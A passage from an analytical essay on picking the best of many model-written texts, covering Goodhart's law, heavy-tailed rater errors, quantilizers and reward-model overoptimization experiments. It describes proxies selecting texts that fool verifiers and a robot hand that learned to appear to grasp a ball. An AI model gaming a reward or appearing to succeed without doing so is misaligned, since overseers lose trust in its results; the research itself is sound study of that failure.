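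*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) falls in between. Three raters compared 400 pairs of dialogues in which language models acted as caregivers for people with dementia. The raters' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.52. Raters could declare a tie, so the formula doesn't apply directly. Without ties, and with each side winning equally often, a kappa of 0.52 would mean 76% agreement and a σ² of about 0.4. When the two systems being compared were similar in quality, kappa fell to 0.43.

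Published figures vary too widely for a chooser to simply adopt one. The researcher would learn more by having a colleague rate some of her forty explanations.

Even then, agreement measures only the errors that the two readers don't share. Suppose she and her colleague agree on 73% of pairs, but half of the variance their impressions share comes from a liking for confident prose. They would calculate that a third of the pick's lead is error, when the true share is two thirds. Adding readers with the same taste would make their estimate of the correlation more precise but would not reveal the mistake. To detect a shared bias, someone has to compare the impressions with a measure of the goal itself, such as the result of an experiment.

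Disagreement between readers can also make the error look larger than it is. Raters in the dementia study explained their choices between close dialogues in ways that showed they had different priorities. If a chooser wants a story she will enjoy rereading, a friend's different taste isn't evidence that she misjudged it.

### When reading time is limited

So far σ² has been the same for every n, which means that reading a hundred explanations takes ten times as long as reading ten. Suppose instead that the researcher has two hours in total and divides them equally. If each minute of reading gives her a fresh, independent glimpse of a text's quality, halving the time per text doubles the error variance, so σ² grows in proportion to n. Let σ² = 0.1n, which gives σ² = 1 when she reads ten explanations for twelve minutes each. The expected quality of the pick is then

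e(n) / √(1 + 0.1n)

The table compares this with a reader who can always spend twelve minutes on each text.

| Samples (n) | Minutes per text | Quality of the pick in two hours | Quality at twelve minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 13 | 9 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.97 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.76 | 1.77 |

With two hours, quality peaks at thirteen explanations, and at a hundred it is lower than at four. Any number from eight to twenty yields at least 96% of the maximum. The best number rises to about fifty with twenty hours and falls to six with twelve minutes.

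If a hurried reader takes her impressions at face value, her pick seems better and better as the batch grows, while its actual quality declines. This resembles overoptimization, but the cause is too little selection. Her choice depends so heavily on chance that her picks become more like random samples. For normal distributions, the selection pressure on the texts is provably at least 0.60 nats at thirteen samples and at most 0.33 nats at a hundred. So reading a larger batch doesn't always apply more selection pressure, even when the reader always picks her favorite.

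The factor of 0.1 is an illustration. The researcher could measure her own factor by rating the same ten explanations twice, weeks apart, first taking twelve minutes for each and then three. The model also makes large batches look worse than they are, because it assumes she divides her time equally. She can drop a hopeless explanation after two sentences and use the time she saves on the promising ones. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends looking hardest at the options that seem best and trying to show that they aren't as good as they seem.

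### Discounting the impression

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew about such options beforehand. In the bell-curve model, this means moving every impression toward the average:

estimated quality = impression / (1 + σ²)

With σ² = 1, an explanation that seems 3.06 standard deviations better than average is estimated to be 1.53 better. The formula doesn't include the number of samples, so the estimate for the best of a hundred is lowered more than the estimate for the best of four only because the text seemed better. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that someone who chooses by such estimates has no reason to expect disappointment if the assumed distributions are correct.

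That condition is hard to meet. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* drew the objection that it often isn't clear what to assume about the options beforehand, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the discount removes the bias only if this assumption is right. But *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a discounting method in simulations and on real data at Meta, and reports that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

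A person who samples texts is in a better position than most decision-makers, because the other samples show what the model typically writes for that prompt. She can move her estimates toward the average impression of the batch and use a colleague's ratings to work out how far. But correctness may not follow a bell curve. If two explanations out of forty are right and the rest are wrong, she needs the probability that her pick is one of the two, and dividing its impression by 1 + σ² doesn't give her that.

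When all impressions are equally reliable, discounting preserves their order, so she picks the same text but expects less of it. The pick can change when some impressions are less reliable than others. Suppose one explanation relies on surface chemistry, which the researcher knows well, and another on quantum calculations, which she can barely follow. The first gives an impression of 1.5 with σ² = 0.25, and the second an impression of 2.0 with σ² = 1. After discounting, the first is worth 1.2 and the second 1.0, so she should choose the first, even though it impressed her less. A reader who doesn't discount will tend to pick texts on subjects she is bad at judging.

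Correcting for bias alone can lead to a worse choice. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with ten options that the decision-maker overrates heavily but judges precisely, and ten that she barely overrates but judges very imprecisely. Subtracting each group's average overrating from its estimates lowers the true value of the option she picks by about 0.40, because she becomes more likely to pick one she judged imprecisely.

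### Asking a second reader

A second person who scores the pick alone can show how much of its lead is real, and no one has to assume a distribution. The researcher chose the text partly because her own error favored it, but her colleague's error did not affect the choice. If both errors have σ² = 1, the best of forty seems 3.06 standard deviations above average to her, while her colleague's score will average 1.53, the true expected quality. Statisticians do the same when they choose a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest.

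A single score from the colleague still has a standard error as large as the spread in quality between texts, so combining the two impressions is better than replacing one with the other. With σ² = 1, the best estimate is a third of their sum.

The colleague must not know how highly the researcher rated the text, and ideally not even that she picked it. He also has to score other samples, mixed in with the pick, so that he judges them all on the same scale. The check works only once per batch. If he dislikes the pick and she brings him her second favorite, then her third, until he approves of one, his error also affects the selection, and his approval is too optimistic as well.

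Alternatively, he can help her choose. If both rate all forty explanations and she picks the one with the highest average, the error variance falls from 1 to 0.5 and the expected quality rises from 1.53 to 1.76. To get the same improvement alone, she would have to read about 97 explanations, which is more than the 80 readings the two of them do together. But his scores are then no longer an independent check, and the winning average overstates the pick's quality by 0.88.

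In either role, the colleague helps only against errors he doesn't share. If both chemists trained in the same laboratory and learned to prefer explanations with a single mechanism, he will overrate the pick for the same reason she did. An experiment on the catalyst would be a check that doesn't depend on their preferences.

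## When does choosing from more samples make the chosen text worse?

In the bell-curve model, the pick keeps improving as the batch grows, provided the reader gives every text the same care. The model assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, and that impression is related to quality in the same way for the most impressive texts as for ordinary ones. If either assumption fails, a larger batch can lead to a worse pick, even if she reads every text equally carefully.

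### Garrabrant's example

Scott Garrabrant illustrates extremal Goodhart with points on a plane. Each point is an option, with its proxy value on the horizontal axis and its goal value on the vertical axis. The two values are correlated and follow bell curves, but only points inside a circle around the average are possible. Someone samples k points and picks the one with the highest proxy value.

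For small k, the circle hardly matters, and points farther to the right also tend to be higher up. As k grows, the pick approaches the rightmost point of the circle. The circle has no height there, so the goal value must be close to zero, the average for all points, whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.7 and a radius of four standard deviations, the average goal values are roughly as follows.

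| Points sampled (k) | Proxy value of the pick | Goal value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

The goal peaks at around a thousand points and then falls while the proxy keeps rising, which is overoptimization. The peak would come earlier with a smaller circle. This circle excludes only about two points in a thousand, so someone who examined a hundred points would probably see a good correlation between the proxy and the goal and no sign of the later fall.

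### What the most impressive texts may be like

For texts, limited length may act as such a boundary. A 200-word explanation of the catalyst can't be as smooth as possible and also mention the two measurements that don't fit. Among ordinary samples, smoothness and correctness probably go together, because a sample that loses its thread is bad on both counts. But among the very smoothest samples, more smoothness leaves less room for the details that correctness requires.

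A base model also imitates many kinds of writing. Most continuations of the researcher's notes will read like more notes, but a few may read like a press release or a crank's polished theory. Writers in those genres care a great deal about how a text reads, so their style could be common among the samples that read best out of ten thousand, even if it is nearly absent from the first ten.

Her preference for a confident tone could fail in the same way, and so could other rules of thumb. A few exact figures suggest that a text addresses the problem, but a figure in every line suggests that the model made them up. Similarly, one apt citation is a good sign, but if the model gives a dozen perfect ones, they probably include some that it invented. These are conjectures that experiments with readers could test.

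Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as another example. They argue that if long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. They call this causal Goodhart and expect it to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. But if a person only picks among samples, a longer one is still more likely to be informative, at least until the person is picking answers so long that only rambling ones reach that length.

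### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Choosing from more samples can also stop helping when there is no boundary and the reader's errors have nothing to do with quality. Whether it does depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Bell curves are light-tailed. A value from a bell curve that is at least four standard deviations above the average has less than a 1% chance of being more than five above it, as Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa note in their blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023).

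Under a bell curve, an extremely strong impression most likely comes from a good text that the reader also overrated, since quality or error alone would have to be improbably large to produce it. With heavy-tailed errors, one huge error is more likely than a large error combined with high quality, so the strongest impressions come mostly from ordinary texts that the reader vastly overrated.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about this question. Both assume that a person accepts any option whose score exceeds a threshold, and that error and quality are independent.

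- If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, and quality has a finite average but no upper limit, then the average quality of the accepted options grows without bound as the threshold rises.
- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and large errors are sufficiently more common than equally large values of quality, then the average quality of the accepted options returns to that of an unselected one.

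The results also apply to best-of-n. Once we know how good the runner-up seems, the winner is a random text from all those the model could write that would seem better. The runner-up therefore acts as a threshold, which rises as n grows.

If the errors are independent of quality, choosing from more samples can't make the chosen text worse on average than one picked at random. For any given error, a text needs at least a certain quality to clear the threshold, and requiring a minimum quality can only raise the average. A researcher who reads a million explanations may have wasted her time, but on average her pick is no worse than the first one she read. Kwa and Thomas call this lack of improvement "catastrophic", by analogy with catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, though a reader objected in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe.

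The chosen text can get worse within a realistic number of samples even if the researcher's errors don't have a strictly heavy tail. Suppose her errors follow a bell curve with σ² = 1, except that one text in a thousand fools her completely. Such a text beats all the others regardless of its quality, and she can't tell two such texts apart.

| Samples (n) | Chance that a text fools her | Quality of the pick |
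|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 40 | 4% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |

The quality of the chosen text peaks at about 140 samples. For a person reading n texts, the result depends mainly on whether a text that could fool her appears at least about once in n samples. The shape of the tail beyond that point hardly affects her.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases in which more selection eventually stops improving quality. With exponentially distributed errors, quality rises to a plateau, and further selection neither raises nor lowers it. With power-law errors, where the chance of an error larger than x falls like a power of x, quality first rises and then drops back to the unselected average. Impression and quality can even become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A bad text needs a larger error than a good one to get into the top group, and the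 larger the error needed, the more a power-law error tends to overshoot it.

In the top group, the correlation between impression and quality can fall to about −0.5. For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the overall correlation is 0.9, the limit is the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which no human reader comes near. But the limit depends on quality having a maximum. In one of their examples, where quality also followed a power law, the harm began only at around the top four-millionth. If quality has a heavier tail than the errors, selection works extremely well.

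So the effect of choosing from more samples depends partly on what the chooser wants. The value of research ideas may be heavy-tailed, with a few ideas worth more than thousands of others combined. If so, the best ideas can still be chosen even when the chooser makes large errors in judging them. Correctness has a maximum, so a fully correct explanation can still lose to a wrong one that the reader greatly overrates.

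### When errors depend on quality

Assuming that error is independent of quality is a strong assumption. Thomas and Kwa expect it to fail in practice, since ambitious plans are often harder to judge, while formal proofs are easy to check. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) showed that even when error and quality are correlated, selection keeps raising quality if the two jointly follow a bell curve and quality varies more than error. Other kinds of dependence can make the chosen text much worse, even when every error follows a bell curve.

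Suppose that one explanation in five is right. The researcher's impressions of right explanations average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Her impressions of wrong ones average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The spread is wider for wrong explanations because there are many more ways to be wrong, and some of them are very impressive. Her judgement is decent, since she prefers a right explanation to a wrong one 71% of the time. Her chance of picking a right explanation from a batch is as follows.

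| Samples (n) | Chance that the pick is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 40 | 24% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

With a hundred samples, she would do better to pick one at random than to pick the most impressive one. An explanation is most likely to be right when its impression is 1.8, and above that, more impressive explanations are more likely to be wrong. If she knew this, she would choose the text closest to 1.8. If the impressions of right and wrong explanations had the same spread, her chances of picking a right one would keep rising with the number of samples.

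Kwa and colleagues give a stranger example. A reader judges very good and very bad texts perfectly, but for texts within one standard deviation of the average her errors have a standard deviation of 2. Her errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the texts in her top 37% have an average quality of 0.74, and those in her top 2% only 0.32, because middling texts that she overrates crowd out the excellent ones. If she misjudged excellent texts just as badly, her top 2% would average 1.1, since she would overrate some of those too. (Kwa and colleagues give zero as the limit under extreme selection. It is in fact 1, because the largest impressions come from the best of the middling texts, but excellent texts remain out of reach.)

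Heavy-tailed errors can make the harm unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have the heaviest tails for the worst options. As the number of samples grows, selection favors ever worse options, and the expected quality of the pick falls toward minus infinity. But a heavier tail doesn't always make quality fall faster. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly with bad options, and quality falls to its minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter. With a lighter tail, a decent option is less likely to have a huge error, so an option that has one is more likely to be bad.

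### Do readers make errors that large?

Thomas and Kwa apply their model to a case almost identical to picking the best of many model-written texts, in which someone samples random documents and keeps those that a human rates highly, hoping to get useful alignment research. Thomas and Kwa don't know whether the quality of such documents is heavy-tailed, so they recommend making sure that the rater's errors aren't heavy-tailed too.

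Nobody seems to have measured the tails of human readers' errors, but Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which developers train to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. One such model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores and found only modest gains. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the errors could still depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why other experiments with reward models found overoptimization.

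A text can seem only so good to a human reader, so her errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a worthless text can still get her highest rating. For example, a proof with one false step in a passage she skims can seem as good as a correct proof. If she chooses at random among the proofs that seem perfect, her pick is correct as often as proofs that seem perfect to her usually are. Once she has one such proof, more samples make her pick no more or less likely to be correct.

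Readers probably do sometimes make errors as large as the whole scale, at least about correctness, but it isn't known how often. If such errors affected one text in ten thousand, they would hardly matter to a researcher who picks the best of forty explanations, but at one in fifty they would decide more than half of her picks. She could estimate her own rate by collecting explanations of phenomena that chemists already understand, ranking them without looking up the answers, and counting how many of her favorites are worthless.

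When a reader wants pleasure from a story, however, it is hard to imagine her misjudging it completely. If the story delights her, she may overestimate how much she will enjoy rereading it, but she has already had some of the pleasure she wanted.

### Is the decline regressional or extremal?

Thomas and Kwa class the failure caused by heavy-tailed, independent errors as regressional, and they called their technical follow-up *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. In their model, the impression is quality plus error across the whole range, including at the top. Their result goes against the usual view that regressional Goodhart is mild. They explain in the comments that they found bad outcomes under independence more interesting to prove, although they consider extremal Goodhart more important overall.

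A reviewer of the post objects that assuming independence rules out the failure people usually fear, where a proxy works in the domain where someone chose it but fails elsewhere. The reviewer argues that an expert normally judges a research proposal soundly, but a cleverly manipulative proposal would mislead the expert, and the resulting error would look nothing like independent noise.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Discounting strong impressions corrects for regressional Goodhart. In principle it also corrects for extremal Goodhart, but only if the person has foreseen how the unusual cases behave. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that people can be trusted to judge proposals that have been heavily optimized to look good to them. Mateusz instead classes extremal Goodhart as a mistake about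 the function that connects two variables, and mistaking a fat tail for a thin one as a calibration error.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart are hard to tell apart when a text fools a reader completely. We can describe it as an ordinary text that she judged with a rare and enormous error, or as an unusual text for which her impressions are unrelated to quality. Data could help to decide. If picks from very large batches are worse on average than random samples, her errors can't be independent of quality, so the simple regressional account is wrong. The decline still might not be extremal, because her errors may also depend on quality among ordinary texts.

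A better test is to predict the decline. The researcher could check a few hundred ordinary samples for correctness, work out how her impressions of them relate to correctness, and calculate how good her pick from ten thousand should be. If the prediction holds, her picks suffer from errors that also occur in ordinary samples. If her picks are much worse than predicted and share some feature that ordinary samples lack, such as leaving out all contrary evidence, the failure is extremal. However, a few hundred samples may not include even one of the rare errors that matter.

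### Drawing at random from the top share

If the most impressive texts are suspect, the chooser can avoid relying on them. Demski and Garrabrant describe the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2015, which picks at random from the top fraction f of the options, such as the top 10%. The options have to come from a trusted distribution, for which the average error is known to be at most c. The pick is then overestimated by at most c/f on average, however the errors are distributed, because no option becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before.

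Suppose the researcher rates explanations from 0 to 100 and overrates an ordinary sample by 2 points on average, counting underrated ones as zero. If she picks at random from the best four of forty, she overrates her pick by at most 20 points on average, even if all her errors fall on the explanations she likes best. If she takes the top one of forty, the limit is 80 points, because best-of-forty makes no text more than forty times as likely as it is in a single sample. If she takes the top one of a thousand, the limit is 2,000 points, which is useless on a scale that ends at 100.

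Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by producing a few enormously overrated texts slightly more often. A comment on their post cites a theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses chi-squared divergence instead, which grows much faster than KL divergence when some texts become far more likely. For best-of-forty, the theorem implies that the pick's average error is at most 4.4 standard deviations above an ordinary sample's, for any error distribution with a finite standard deviation.

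If the reader's errors are harmless, quantilizing gives her a somewhat worse text on average than choosing the top-rated one. In the bell-curve model with σ² = 1, a random choice from the four top-rated texts of forty has an expected quality of 1.19, compared with 1.53 for the top-rated text. The next table shows the trade-off for a thousand texts, first with bell-curve errors only and then with one text in a thousand that fools the reader completely.

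| Rule | Quality if no text fools her | Quality if one in a thousand does | Chance of picking a text that fools her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top text | 2.3 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Draw from the top 10 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 10% |
| Draw from the top 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1% |

A reader can quantilize without a thousand texts. Taking the first text that meets a fixed standard is also a random draw from the top share, so people who stop at the first good text, as janus does, are already roughly quantilizing. They lose the protection against Goodhart's law if they keep raising the standard.

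Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is unclear where to get a trusted distribution or how to estimate its average error. A base model's output is an obvious candidate, because most of it is too poor to fool anyone. But the researcher can estimate c only by checking a sample of explanations against the truth. Choosing f is also risky, because a smaller fraction may seem to give better and better results until it suddenly fails. She can't predict the failure from her impressions of the texts she picks, because those impressions keep improving.

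## Do the overoptimization curves of reward models predict what happens with a human chooser?

In experiments where a reward model picks the best of many texts, its picks often improve as the number of texts grows, then get worse past some point. These experiments are a good guide to how quickly a person's gains shrink as she reads more texts, but a poor guide to when she should stop or whether her picks would ever get worse. The best-known experiment treated human judgement as the goal, but when a person reads the texts and chooses for herself, her judgement is the proxy.

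### How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization

A program can use a reward model's scores to pick the best of n texts. Testing when this goes wrong would mean asking people to judge the picks at many values of n, and the differences are so small that this would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a second reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human judgements, and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

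This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and his colleagues used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and these were the proxies. A language model then wrote n answers to a prompt, a proxy picked one, and the gold model scored the pick. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score first rose and later fell as n grew. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the formula

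R = d(α − βd)

Here R is zero for a single sample, and one unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted the results when they sampled up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

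Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold scores of their picks fell less under strong selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that the peak depends more on the chooser than on the writer.

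Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy's score for its pick rises roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, the gold score also rises in proportion to d, but more slowly. They therefore interpret the difference between the two slopes, which depends on α, as regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term, which bends the curve downward, mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection finds answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

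No experiment in the paper separates the two effects. Gao and colleagues prove that regressional error can't cause a decline if the errors follow a bell curve or are very small, and they acknowledge that errors with another distribution could. They don't expect their results to include adversarial Goodhart, because they consider the models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

### A worked example

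The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration. The last column of the table shows the same curve with β = 0, which is close to what the bell-curve model predicts for a reader whose errors are as large as the real differences between texts.

| Samples (n) | Pressure in nats | Quality if β = 0.25 | Quality if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
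| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 40 | 2.71 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 3.16 |

With β = 0.25, quality peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 samples. Ten samples give 83% of the maximum, and any number from 30 to about 1,000 gives at least 95%. The pick from 60,000 samples is still slightly better than the pick from four. If the formula held that far, the pick would be worse than a random sample only beyond about 24 million samples.

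The best number of samples, n, is very sensitive to β because pressure grows only logarithmically with n. The peak is at 43 samples if β is 0.3 and at about 1,400 if β is 0.2. Predicting the best n therefore requires precise values of both coefficients. But a moderate error in n makes little difference to the result, because the curve is flat near its peak.

The formula also describes an average, and results for single prompts can be quite different. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a small proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten samples it picked a sponge, the right answer. Out of a hundred it picked a tornado, and out of 30,000 a pothole. The proxy's score rose each time, while the gold score went from 0.48 to −0.34 and then to 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole slightly higher than the correct answer. Anyone who knows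 the riddle would disagree, so even the gold model represents a person imperfectly.

### Earlier results with human raters and maths problems

Two OpenAI experiments from 2021 measured the goal without a gold model. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. A reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons then picked the best of 64 answers. Human raters preferred its picks to single answers 68% of the time. According to OpenAI, even the best of four was significantly better than a single answer.

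If the raters had shared the reward model's preferences exactly, they would have preferred its pick from 64 samples to a single answer 64/65 of the time, or 98.5%. In the bell-curve model, the actual rate of 68% means that the raters judged the picks to be about two thirds of a standard deviation better than single answers. A chooser with exactly the raters' preferences would have gained 2.3 standard deviations. Part of the shortfall comes from the reward model's errors and part from inconsistency among the raters.

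Nakano and colleagues also found that a second reward model, trained on different comparisons, predicted well how strongly people would prefer the best-of-n answers. This supports using a gold model in place of human raters, at least up to 64 samples. But raters may prefer answers that are false, since they had difficulty spotting subtle false statements. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards references that raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence.

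Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and used it to pick among many solutions to school maths problems. Each pick could be checked exactly against the right final answer. The share of problems solved rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. By the best-of-n formula, 400 samples correspond to a KL divergence of at most 5.0 nats.

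Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These are rare samples that the verifier scores far too high. Nobody wrote them to deceive it, so this isn't adversarial Goodhart. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a verifier much smaller than the model writing the solutions could still be useful, and they suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse rules of thumb. A person who judges a proof by whether it looks orderly would have the same weakness.

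### Recent theory on when best-of-n declines

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a result that doesn't depend on how the scorer acquired its errors. Let ε be the typical size of its error on an ordinary sample, measured as the root mean square. Let B be the range of possible quality, and let C be large if the model rarely writes texts as good as the ones we hope for. Then, apart from constants and a logarithm, and provided n is large enough compared with C, the pick falls short of those texts by at most

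B·C/n + ε·√n

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good text, but the second term grows because the batch is also more likely to contain a text that the scorer greatly overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow like ε·√n. In their experiments with a reward model picking solutions to maths problems, accuracy first improved with n and then declined.

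The proof doesn't require the scorer to be a trained model, so it also covers a person who reads every text with equal care. Suppose the researcher with the catalyst rates explanations from 0 to 100, with a typical error of 5 points. Ignoring the constants, the second term is 32 points for forty samples. For four hundred it is 100 points, the full length of her scale, so the bound is useless. But the bound describes the worst case, in which all her large errors fall on the texts she would pick. In the bell-curve model, her picks never get worse. The theorem therefore shows only that a decline is possible for her.

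Huang and colleagues note that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for a single prompt. They propose drawing a text at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, instead of taking the top one. This resembles a quantilizer, except that higher-scoring texts are more likely to be chosen. The quality this method guarantees doesn't fall as n grows.

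*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) questions whether average quality is the right measure. If we can observe only which of two texts people prefer, there may be no true numerical quality to average. The paper instead measures how often the pick would beat a random sample, and defines the scorer's error as how often it ranks two ordinary samples wrongly. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is about as good as any method can be, though it still does worse when n is too large. The researcher could estimate her own error rate from pairs of explanations whose correctness she can check, but to choose n well she would also need to know how her errors affect her top picks.

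Aminian and colleagues derived a bound on the shortfall that stays finite no matter how large n gets. It depends on the scorer's largest error on any text, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Huang and colleagues use the typical error. In an experiment with up to 256 answers per prompt, harmlessness, as judged by a language model, declined at large n when a weak reward model picked the answers. The softmax rule, which sometimes takes a lower-rated answer, reduced the decline. A person who is somewhat inconsistent in her final choice may get similar protection by accident, though she would sometimes reject the best answer.

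### Choosers who only accept or reject

People often sort texts into acceptable and unacceptable without scoring them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a verifier that does the same. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct. The verifier accepts correct samples with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, and a program submits one of the accepted samples at random. If it accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. The probability of success after n samples is then

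(a/s)·[1 − (1 − s)ⁿ], where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

Suppose p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The success rate is 48% with four samples, 66% with ten and 69% with forty, and it can't go higher. If the verifier never accepted a wrong sample, the rate would be 55% with four samples and almost 100% with forty. So false acceptances matter little in a small batch, but they limit the success rate of a large one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that the shortfall depends on the verifier's errors and on how well the model's samples cover the good answers.

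For a single problem, the success rate levels off but does not fall. A decline can appear when the problems vary in difficulty and a wrong answer is worse than none. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that keep sampling until a solution passes a set of tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the harm from wrong solutions that passed outweighed the benefit of further correct ones.

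An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has a 0.5 chance of solving half of the problems on each attempt and can never solve the rest. The tests pass all correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. With up to ten attempts per problem, the program gets a correct solution for 48% of the problems and a wrong one for 22%. With up to forty attempts, the correct share is still 48%, but the wrong share rises to 46%. The extra attempts go almost entirely to problems the model can't solve, where any solution that passes is wrong.

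The same reasoning applies if the researcher reads until an explanation convinces her. If she rejects thirty-nine and finds the fortieth convincing, she should consider that the model may be unable to explain her catalyst, and that the fortieth may be the first wrong explanation she failed to catch.

### Human judgement as goal and as proxy

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model stood for human judgement and the smaller models learned to imitate it. A person who reads the samples herself takes the place of the smaller models, but her goal, such as a correct explanation, has no counterpart in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture another source of overoptimization, the mismatch between people's labels and what people want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so.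 OpenAI also notes in its post that human preferences can fail to measure what we care about, and sets the problem aside. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the ratings people give in controlled settings as a stand-in for what users want.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual checks of maths solutions for different numbers of samples. The automatic check gave higher accuracy throughout, and taking more samples didn't close the gap. Solutions that passed only the automatic check were more common on harder problems. A curve that relies on an imperfect label can therefore overstate how good the picks are at every n, even where they seem to be improving.

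The curves may still help predict what happens with a human chooser. Reward models are trained on human judgements, so they probably overrate some of the same features people do. Readers, like reward models, may also lack experience with the texts that strong selection finds. For example, a chemist who trusts clear, well-organized explanations may be misled by a base model's most polished samples.

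But a person's errors differ from a proxy's. The proxies learned from at most 90,000 comparisons, and their errors shrank with more data and more parameters. The researcher's errors come from gaps in her knowledge of chemistry, from her tastes and from tiredness, and nobody knows how to place them on the same scale as the proxies' errors. The trend in β shows how well small models imitate a larger model of the same type, so it doesn't imply that a human brain, being much larger than any of the proxies, has a β near zero. Gao and colleagues also warn that correlations between reward models could make their results misleading.

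A person can also change how she judges while she reads. A reward model only assigns the tornado answer a score, but a person would notice that it makes no sense as an answer to the riddle. If she finds an invented measurement in one explanation, she can look for invented measurements in the others. This protects her well against absurd answers but less well against subtle errors.

Her attention is also likely to change with n. A reward model scores its 60,000th answer the same way as its first, whereas the researcher may be skimming by the thirtieth. The formula for R holds the proxy fixed across batches, but in her case a larger batch also makes the proxy worse. Her picks could start to get worse after a dozen texts, as in the earlier example where she had only two hours.

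### Which predictions carry over

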